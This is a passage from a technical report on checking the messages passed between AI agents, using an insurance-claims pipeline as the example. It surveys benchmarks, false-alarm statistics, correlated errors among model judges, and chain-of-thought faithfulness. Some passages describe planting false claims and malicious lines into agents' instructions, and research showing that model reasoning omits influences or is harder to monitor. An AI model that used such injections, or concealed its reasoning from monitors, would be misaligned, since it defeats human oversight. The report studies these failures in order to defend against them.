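The chain prevented every violation largely because the agents narrowed the policy until much of the real work became impossible. The insurer's grants could cause the same problem, because they can only narrow as they are passed along. The authorisation service should work out each grant from the recorded task rather than leave the agents to guess how much authority later steps will need. The first defence might do better in practice than in the test, where the software automatically approved every action that the user would normally have been asked to confirm.

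More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff. If a restriction is missing from the second message, comparing the third message with the second can't recover it. Comparing the first handoff with the task is therefore the most valuable check.

A strong lead model doesn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol often left out the restriction when it restated a task. When all the agents ran on Sol, the groups with supervisors took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks on average, compared with 24.9% when the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out Sol's instructions. The restriction disappeared about as often in both cases, but Nano acted on the incomplete instructions far more often.

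Comparing messages with the task doesn't replace a source check, because Faults 3 and 4 are both consistent with Dana's request. The task may also change for good reasons, for example if a second invoice arrives, and Dana should then approve a new baseline. If an agent's message could update the baseline, the small changes would accumulate again.

### Systems that check messages between agents

Several systems from 2026 combine these methods and place them between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a layer that intercepts each message:

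1. A language model splits the message into small claims.
2. An entailment model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. Supported claims pass, contradicted ones fail and the rest are uncertain.
3. Depending on the setting, the layer either forwards uncertain claims with a warning label or looks for evidence in a knowledge base, and a language model decides.
4. If any claim fails, the layer holds the message back, returns the failed claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction. It limits the number of retries.

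The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks, sometimes disguising them as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives the averages. A safe result is a usable one without the planted claim, and the token and time figures are per safe result.

| Method | Safe results | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
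| Layer, fastest setting | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Layer, strictest setting | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The strictest setting scored five percentage points higher than the fastest but used almost three times as many tokens, so the insurer would probably want it only for expensive insurance claims. The checks barely helped on their own. When the researchers kept them but removed the step that holds messages back and returns failed claims, the final result avoided the planted claim only 3% of the time, compared with 2% with no defence.

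These results also depend on the knowledge base, which the researchers built. A deployed layer may not have the document that refutes a false claim. For example, Fault 4 would pass if the insurer's knowledge base contained only the original policy.

*Maat* describes a commercial system of the same name that checks handoffs without a language model. It compares each handoff with a contract, which is a set of rules and approved values the operator writes in advance. In a simulated health-insurance workflow, an agent passed on a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810, and the system stopped it before payment.

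The tests covered 522 runs in six simulated businesses. The system stopped 94 of them, and a manual review found that 35 of those stops (37%) were false alarms. The most common cause was that the software carried a stricter setting over from earlier runs. In four cases, it stopped a correct decision to pay nothing because the contract required a payment. When false alarms are counted as failed work, the agents did worse with the system than without it in four of the six businesses. This did not show in the first version of the paper because some of its scoring counted any stop as a success. The developer has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs. The insurer should test its rules on correct claims too, including refusals and claims worth less than the excess.

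Turning meaning into rules can still be worth the effort. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator extracted each requirement from a user's request as an exact quotation and a rule that code could test. Software signed the list, and code later compared the final decision with every rule. On the same Qwen3-8B runs, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, while a language model acting as checker caught 59.0%. The tasks were synthetic and had exact numerical answers, which favours code.

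The code still missed some unsafe decisions because of errors in the list of requirements. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list, no unsafe decision got through. When they instead added one malicious line before the orchestrator extracted the requirements, the share of unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b, because the code was enforcing a list that was already wrong. The insurer would have the same problem if it let an agent translate Dana's request into rules and never compared those rules with what she wrote.

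Chen and colleagues also designed a gate that checked the list before the software signed it, mainly for missing requirements. On recorded runs, it blocked every unsafe decision the malicious line had caused. But they call this a best case because they built the gate's word lists from the same templates as the attacks. The gate also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

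## Measuring whether checks catch subtly wrong reasoning

Every check described so far will let some wrong handoffs through and flag some correct ones. A check's miss rate is the share of wrong handoffs it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct handoffs it flags. Before relying on a check, the insurer needs both rates for subtle errors such as Faults 3 and 4, where the message is well formed and plausible but wrong.

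Several benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) measure how well language models find such errors. The models do well on mathematics but much worse on long records of agents at work.

### Noticing, locating and explaining

Suppose a checker reads the assessment in Fault 4. It notices the error if it flags the message, locates it if it points to the excess, and explains it if it reports that an amendment had raised the excess to $1,000. Noticing the error is enough to hold the payment. Locating it saves the reviewer from rereading the whole file, and the developers can learn from a correct explanation that the assessor agent has stopped searching for amendments.

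A checker can have one of these three abilities without the others. It might flag the claim only because the repair invoice looks high. That would stop a wrong payment, but for the wrong reason, and the checker would probably pass the next claim with the same fault. So a benchmark score means little unless readers know which ability it measures.

### Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution

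*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A model has to identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled the solutions, and a label counted only if three of them agreed.

The main score, F1, combines the share of wrong solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step (a) with the share of correct solutions that it passes (b):

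F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

This formula gives a low score to a model that accepts or rejects too many solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every correct solution to the school exercises but found the wrong step in only 15.5% of the incorrect ones, so its F1 was 27%.

OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with an average F1 of 87.9%, while GPT-4o scored 61.9%. On the hardest set of problems, o1-mini found the first wrong step in 75% of wrong solutions and accepted 92% of correct ones. It may have noticed errors in more than 75% of the wrong solutions, because a model that notices an error but names the wrong step gets no credit. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

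Researchers still use the benchmark to compare small checkers trained to catch subtly wrong reasoning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports one such comparison, in which a checker trained on automatically generated labels did very badly. This suggests that such labels are a poor substitute for human ones.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right final answer. They found them in only 3.5% of such solutions to the school exercises, but in 51.8% of such solutions to the hardest problems. An insurer that tested its assessor only by comparing final payments could likewise miss a lot of bad reasoning.

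### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, did something similar for groups of agents. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 records of agents failing to answer real-world questions. A model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The model is told that every record is a failure, so the test measures whether it can locate a mistake but not whether it would notice that there was one.

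With GPT-4o, reading the whole record at once was the best way to find the agent responsible for a failure, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the record one step at a time was the best way to find the step that caused the failure, and it was right 14.2% of the time. On records of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

On records of at most ten steps, giving the model the correct answer to the original question raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%. That answer isn't available when checking live claims.

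The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. On the one system with enough records to compare, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An insurer could use a checker like this to find its weakest agent, even if the verdict on any single claim is unreliable.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the 126 shorter records from Who&When. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of them, and in separate repeated runs GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. In 2025, GPT-4o had scored about 13% on these records when reading each in a single pass, roughly the same as guessing. The comparison is approximate, partly because *CatchBench* cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

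Some of the best models of 2026 miss the decisive step about half the time, even when the records are short and the models have been told that something went wrong.

### Naming the kind of error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested a limited form of explanation. A model reads the full trace of an agent's run, often hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and lists the errors, giving each a location and a category, such as misreading a tool's output. The 148 traces contain 841 errors.

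Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. On web research traces, its accuracy was 54.6% for location alone and 18.3% for location and category together. On software traces, the figures were 23.8% and 5.0%. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

These scores date from May 2025 and are now out of date, but they show that a model's scores for locating errors and explaining them can differ widely. About 42% of the errors were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, so many weren't subtle. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures, in which an agent loses earlier information or instructions. These failures are similar to the dropped conditions that matter at handoffs.

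*RecordRoute* (2026) similarly counts an attribution as correct only if the agent, the step and the type of error all match. Even a correct error type explains little, though. "Misread a document" would be correct for Fault 3, but a developer couldn't learn from it which phrase in the plumber's report the assessor misread.

### Noticing natural failures in long runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on noticing failures. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The failures arose naturally, and people marked the first mistake in each failed run. Because the benchmark also includes correct runs, it can measure noticing a failure separately from locating the mistake.

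Rahman and colleagues tested six models and published their precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of failed runs that a model flags). The table shows two models with opposite tendencies. The false alarm rates here are calculated from the published figures and the number of correct runs.

| Task | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Named the exact first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
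| Software repair | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 22% |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 7% |
| Computer terminal | GPT-5.5 | 2% | 79% | 32% |
| Computer terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 51% | 25% |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.5 | 21% | 11% | 63% |
| Data analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 0% | 39% |

On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs. Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the failures, so neither would be much use as an automatic gate. Both models did better on data analysis, though that set has only 102 runs. The test didn't include the newer Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

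The published F1 scores make noticing failed runs look easier than it was. Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the terminal tasks, at 88%, but 541 of those 721 runs had failed, so a checker that flagged every run without reading it would score 86%. On software repair, the best model scored 70%, and flagging every run would score 68%. These F1 scores combine precision and recall, whereas ProcessBench uses a different F1 formula, under which flagging every run would score zero.

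Locating an error isn't always a well-defined task. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs in their wider collection, because the failure built up gradually. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) deals with a related difficulty, which is that a run can contain several errors and only some of them matter to the outcome. It uses 486 hand-labelled runs from customer service and software engineering, with up to about 120 steps each.

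A small checker can improve on these results. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs and report that it located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models did. When Scout picked the best of several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. Picking the best of several attempts is easier than deciding whether one attempt is good enough, but the result suggests that an insurer with a few thousand labelled claims could train a useful checker.

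### How far the results on mathematics carry over

Success at finding mistakes in maths doesn't carry over very far to software repair. In December 2024, o1-mini found the first wrong step in at least three quarters of the wrong maths solutions at every level of difficulty. In 2026, the best of six much newer models found the first mistake in 27% of failed software repairs.

One reason is that a mathematical solution usually contains everything a checker needs, as does the message in Fault 2. Faults 3 and 4 depend on other documents, so even a model that is excellent at following an argument can have no way to discover a missing amendment.

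Mathematics also has settled answers. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions and still discarded about 30% of the cases, mainly because the experts couldn't agree. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most contested cases, and contested cases are common in insurance. For example, two experienced claims handlers could disagree about whether a pipe burst if a joint leaked for a day and then gave way.

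Length probably matters too. The maths solutions average between five and nine steps, while the software and terminal runs average about 30. Models did best on the data analysis runs, which average ten steps, but this is weak evidence because the tasks differ and a random guess is more likely to be right in a short run.

An insurer can reasonably use a maths score to choose which models to try as checkers, but for little else. Scores on long runs could instead understate how well a model would check the insurer's handoffs, because one assessment with three source documents is much easier to read than a hundred steps in a terminal. None of these benchmarks tests a single handoff with its sources, so the insurer has to measure that itself.

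### When one handoff in a hundred is wrong

Most working systems contain far fewer errors than benchmarks do, so a larger share of a check's flags are false alarms. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 handoffs are subtly wrong. A check catches 70 of them and falsely flags 297 (3%) of the 9,900 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
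| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 367 flags, or about 19%, are real. The check still cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.31%, since 30 of the 9,633 messages that pass are wrong.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching additional errors does. If the check caught 90 errors instead of 70, that share would rise only from 19% to 23%. If it still caught 70 but falsely flagged 1% of correct messages instead of 3%, the share would rise to 41%. The share also depends on how common errors are. With 500 wrong handoffs in 10,000, 55% of the original check's flags would be correct.

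A check with low precision can still save money. Suppose each review takes ten minutes, reviewers cost the insurer $50 an hour, and each error costs it $500, as in Fault 4. Reviewing 367 flags takes about 61 hours and costs about $3,100, and it prevents up to $35,000 in wrong payments.

On software repair, GPT-5.5's flags had a precision of 61%, but about half of the runs had failed. With the same detection and false alarm rates and one error in a hundred, the insurer's check would catch 82 errors and raise about 5,400 false alarms, so only 1.5% of its flags would be real. The reviews would cost about $46,000 and prevent $41,000 in wrong payments. With GPT-5.5's rates on data analysis, the check would catch 79 errors and raise about 1,080 false alarms, so 7% of its flags would be real. A false alarm rate of 3% is therefore an ambitious target, and the insurer shouldn't assume it has reached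 that rate until it has tested the check.

### Testing a pipeline with inserted faults

The insurer can test its checker by inserting known faults into correct handoffs:

1. Collect several hundred old claims that people have confirmed as correct, including refusals and claims below the excess.
2. List the types of fault that matter, such as a wrong cause, an outdated excess and a dropped condition. Insert one fault into each test handoff and adjust the other fields so that the message still passes the schema and the invariant. Otherwise the test only measures those checks again.
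3. Create the fault upstream where possible. Hiding the amendment from the assessor and letting it write its own message produces a more natural Fault 4 than editing the number afterwards.
4. Mix the faulty handoffs with correct ones in random order and keep the checker blind. It shouldn't see labels, revealing file names or the number of faults, and nobody should tune its prompt on the same claims.
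5. Ask two people to label every handoff without seeing the checker's verdict, and a third to settle disagreements. They may find that an inserted fault changed nothing important, or that a supposedly correct old claim was wrong all along.
6. Report the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each type of fault. Record separately whether the checker pointed to the right field and gave the right reason.

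Labelling takes the most work. Software can often record that a run failed, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes, but finding the decisive mistake requires expensive experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 records and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

A language model can do the labelling instead, but it mustn't be the model under test. In one part of *CatchBench*, an agent's permission counted as unnecessary only if two models agreed that it was. Zhao and colleagues point out that each of those models would then have perfect recall, because it had flagged every permission that counted, so they scored a third model instead.

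The labellers also need a rule about what counts as the agent's error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out, since the cause was obvious. Rahman and colleagues judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. That is fair when the aim is to improve the agent, but a payment that is $500 too high is wrong whether or not the assessor could have known. To test a handoff check, the insurer should label whether the message is correct, not whether the agent was at fault.

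Suppose the insurer's test gave these results, with no correct handoff flagged for more than one reason:

| Type of fault | Missed, out of 100 inserted | False alarms of this type, out of 1,000 correct handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | 8 | 12 |
| Outdated excess | 72 | 3 |
| Dropped condition | 0 | 15 |

Overall, the check misses 80 of the 300 inserted faults, or 27%, and has a false alarm rate of 3%. These rates are similar to those in the earlier calculation. But the 27% depends on the insurer inserting equal numbers of each type of fault. If most of its real errors involve an outdated excess, the check will miss nearly three quarters of them.

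### What zero misses can prove

The checker in this example caught all 100 dropped conditions, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. A checker that misses 1% of such faults would catch all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

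(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. With 100 trials and no misses, the insurer can rule out only miss rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 trials, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Only faulty handoffs count as trials here. If a test contains 1,000 correct handoffs and 20 faulty ones, a check that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of faults. (The approximation gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.) The trials also have to be independent. A hundred copies of one claim with different customer names are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Zhao and colleagues left a newer, much larger version of Who&When out of their benchmark partly because they couldn't tell which inserted faults came from the same original run.

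The same bound applies to false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged none of the 64 correct data analysis runs in TRAVERSE, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.7%. At that rate, it would raise about 460 false alarms in the insurer's 10,000 handoffs, compared with 58 correct flags.

### Why inserted faults may be easier to catch

Even a large test with inserted faults can overstate how well a checker works, because an edit can leave traces that natural errors don't. Zhao and colleagues inserted faults into real agent runs by changing the record of which earlier step a later one relied on. A simple rule found every altered record, because the edits had left a pattern that never occurs in untouched runs. The team made a second set without this pattern, but people haven't yet confirmed that its faults are realistic. The team doesn't count either set as evidence of how well a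 method works.

They found a similar giveaway in a collection of agents' permissions, where the one permission each task needed always came first in the list. A rule that flagged everything after the first entry found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. A language model did almost as well on that collection, with an F1 of 99%, but scored between 36% and 74% on three collections of configurations not built for testing. The labels in those three collections came from other models and are less reliable, which may explain part of the gap.

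A difference as simple as edited messages being slightly shorter than the originals could give away the insurer's faulty handoffs. Before trusting its results, the insurer should test whether a rule that ignores meaning, such as one based on message length, can pick out those handoffs. It should also run the correct handoffs through the same editing software, so that any traces of editing appear in both groups.

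Natural errors also tend to be more coherent than inserted ones. If someone changes "slow leak" to "burst pipe" in a finished assessment, other details may still point to a leak, but an assessor that misread the report will choose details that support its mistake. People also insert faults they can think of, and designers have probably already written checks for those, while the errors that remain in a working system are the ones nobody noticed.

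Planted faults aren't always easier to locate than natural ones. The best method Zhao and colleagues tested found 31% of planted faults, compared with 45% for the best method on the natural failures in Who&When, though the two sets come from very different runs.

The insurer should therefore add natural errors to its test set whenever complaints, corrections or audits reveal them. It should also ask people to review a random sample of the messages that passed the check, which is slow when errors are rare. If 0.31% of passed messages are wrong, a review of 300 would find about one error on average. To support a figure as low as 0.3%, reviewers would need to check about 1,000 messages and find no errors.

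## Choosing checkers that do not share the same mistakes

Suppose the insurer's checker misses 30 of every 100 wrong handoffs. The insurer adds another checker that also misses 30 in 100, and holds any message that either one flags. If the new checker misses 30% of the errors that got past the original one, only 9 remain. This assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent, so an error that one misses is no harder than average for the other. If the new checker misses 60% of those errors instead, 18 remain. In general:

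joint miss rate = first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate on the errors that the first one missed

Here, that is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

The formula doesn't include the second checker's overall miss rate, so the checker that performs best on its own may not be the best one to add. Suppose the first checker misses 30 of 100 errors. One candidate for the second checker misses 20 of the 100, but 18 of those are among the 30. A weaker candidate misses 40, but only 6 of the 30. Adding the stronger candidate leaves 18 errors undetected, and adding the weaker one leaves 6. The weaker one is the better choice unless it raises too many false alarms. If each checker flags 3% of correct handoffs, the two together can flag up to 6%.

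### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. It measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on many right answers. On Helm, the models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

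The insurer's `cause` field also has three wrong values for any claim. If two assessors both get the cause wrong, comparing their answers reveals the error only when they choose different wrong values. At Helm's rate, their wrong answers would differ 40% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy. The basic calculation is:

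similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option.

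Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

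Recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err on the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The error rate was about 8%, so a second judge errs on roughly 60% of the items the first gets wrong. Checking a handoff is a different task from choosing the better response, so the insurer's figure could be higher or lower.

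Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of about 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were together equivalent to 1.4. These figures measure how much statistical evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote will be.

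Judges that make different mistakes are little help if they make too many. In the same test, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, but a vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share.

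The pattern has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. An insurer can't tell from the developers' names how much two models' errors overlap, so it has to measure the overlap on its own claims.

### What a second model adds

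Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second model but don't remove it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine kinds of task. It measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 90% of the assessor's messages are right, and 96% of those that pass the check are right, the gain is six percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Similarly, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that on questions about medical images, every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though it wasn't told which model had written them.

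Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh session of the same model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors between them. Two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%.

Song's counts can be used to test whether the two models miss errors independently. In this pair of reviews, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all 150, but 69% of the 94 that Claude missed. The two reviews together left 65 errors undetected, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

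The experiment doesn't prove that using a different model caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and could not check the remaining Claude records against raw output. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The result suggests a benefit, but the evidence is too weak for an insurer to rely on a gain of 14 percentage points.

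*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study that compared several fact-checking procedures on 300 claims, using the same evidence for each. In the most elaborate procedure, two models proposed findings with quotations, an auditor model judged what each quotation established, and code derived the verdict. Between 77% and 81% of these verdicts were right. Using an auditor from another model family did not make them more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

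Repeating a check with the same model also helped in this study. A small model judged 186 claims correctly on one reading and 196 by majority vote over five readings, with the evidence in a different order each time. Letting the elaborate procedure overrule the small model instead gave 195 correct judgments at a similar cost.

### Documents that neither party has

Even two very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete file, as the assessor and the checker would in Fault 4 without the amendment.

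Pavlíček and colleagues offer some support for expecting a good checker to decline when evidence is missing. When they removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, their procedures gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of claims, and some of those verdicts may have been right because a model can remember facts from its training. But unrelated passages make it fairly obvious that evidence is missing, whereas the insurer's file contains a genuine policy with a clear figure, so the checker has no reason to decline.

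This problem is easier to fix than a shared blind spot in the models, because a database query can supply the missing amendment.

### Persuasive explanations

Suppose the assessor sends an explanation with the form: "The seepage in the report came from an older repair, and the pipe itself failed suddenly." This sounds reasonable even if the plumber wrote nothing like it. A judge that starts from the explanation may interpret the report to fit it instead of evaluating the report on its own.

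Language models can give too much weight to how evidence sounds. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models responded to a methodical-sounding description, but they took almost no account of whether its statistics were possible. Letting the models reason before answering didn't fix this. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite research in which a judge's score moved towards an earlier score it had seen, even when it was told to ignore that score. The insurer should therefore hide the assessor's conclusion from the checker rather than ask the checker to disregard it.

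The checker then gets an open question, such as "What cause does the plumber's report give?", instead of "Does the report describe a burst pipe?" Ordinary code compares the answer with the assessor's `cause` field. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly hid from the auditor whether the other models had offered a quotation for or against the claim.

The main reason to show the checker the assessor's explanation is that it can contain useful evidence. The assessor may have found a second letter from the plumber that corrects the report, and a checker that doesn't have the letter will raise a false alarm. The insurer can keep most of the benefit of withholding the explanation by having the checker record its answer first. If that answer differs from the assessor's, the checker can then look up the documents that the explanation cites.

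### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A checker could read the assessor's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the factors that determined the answer, but the text may leave those factors out.

Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

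*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters at a handoff because the receiver usually gets the answer but not the private reasoning.

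Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being false. When they let models write more, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that a model's written reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if it doesn't record everything that influenced the answer (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025).

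How closely a model's written reasoning matches its internal activity also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the two matched much more closely as the model worked, especially in DeepSeek-R1. But Anthropic found less faithful reasoning on harder questions, possibly because the hints in its tests supplied the answer, so the model no longer had to work it out.

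A reader may also be unable to tell which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from different points in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, a step in which the model checked its work did not change the probability of the final answer, while a similar-looking step raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models acting as judges found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score the data allowed. A specially trained checker came close to that limit on wrong answers, which is encouraging for finding errors, but not on right ones.

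Useful reasoning may be getting harder to access. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with previous models.

The insurer can still use the assessor's reasoning to find documents and investigate mistakes, but it shouldn't treat convincing reasoning as proof of the answer. It usually doesn't need to know whether the reasoning is faithful, because it can check the answer itself. If the plumber's report describes a burst pipe and the current excess is $500, the payment is right however the assessor arrived at it.

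### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who rely on checkers often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is true of many mathematical problems. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 work by multiplying them. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematical and logical tasks.

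Software with good tests has the same advantage, because running the tests is quicker than writing the program. But a program can pass every test and still fail in a case that nobody thought to test. A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee, because a program called a proof checker can verify that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. However, it can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant. The insurer could have a flawless proof that a $4,800 invoice with a $500 excess leads to a $4,300 payment, and the payment would still be wrong because the actual excess is $1,000.

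*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on eligibility rules in which some exceptions had exceptions of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 90% on one set of these rules in March and 98.5% in April, under the same name. The paper recommends translating the rules into code, which gives the same result every time. A person still has to confirm that the code matches the policy.

Checking an answer saves much less work when the answer depends on judgement. To decide whether a joint that leaked for a day and then gave way counts as a burst pipe, a checker has to interpret the same report and policy wording as the assessor. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved problems better were generally also better at checking answers. Errors can also be harder to find in a more capable assessor's work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude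 Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

Most of the advantage disappears when the error is an omission. A checker can confirm that an amendment exists by finding one document, but to confirm that no amendment exists, it has to search everywhere an amendment could be, which is the same work the assessor should have done. Consistent with this, the four reviewers in Song's breakdown found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of cases where a required function was missing.

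### Ways to gain independence

The insurer can change the checker's model, its information, its method or which parts of the assessor's work it receives. Each change removes a different source of shared error.

| Method | Shared error it can reduce | What can still go wrong | Effect on Fault 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family | Habits and gaps from the same training | Both models read the same incomplete file | Little if the amendment is missing from the file |
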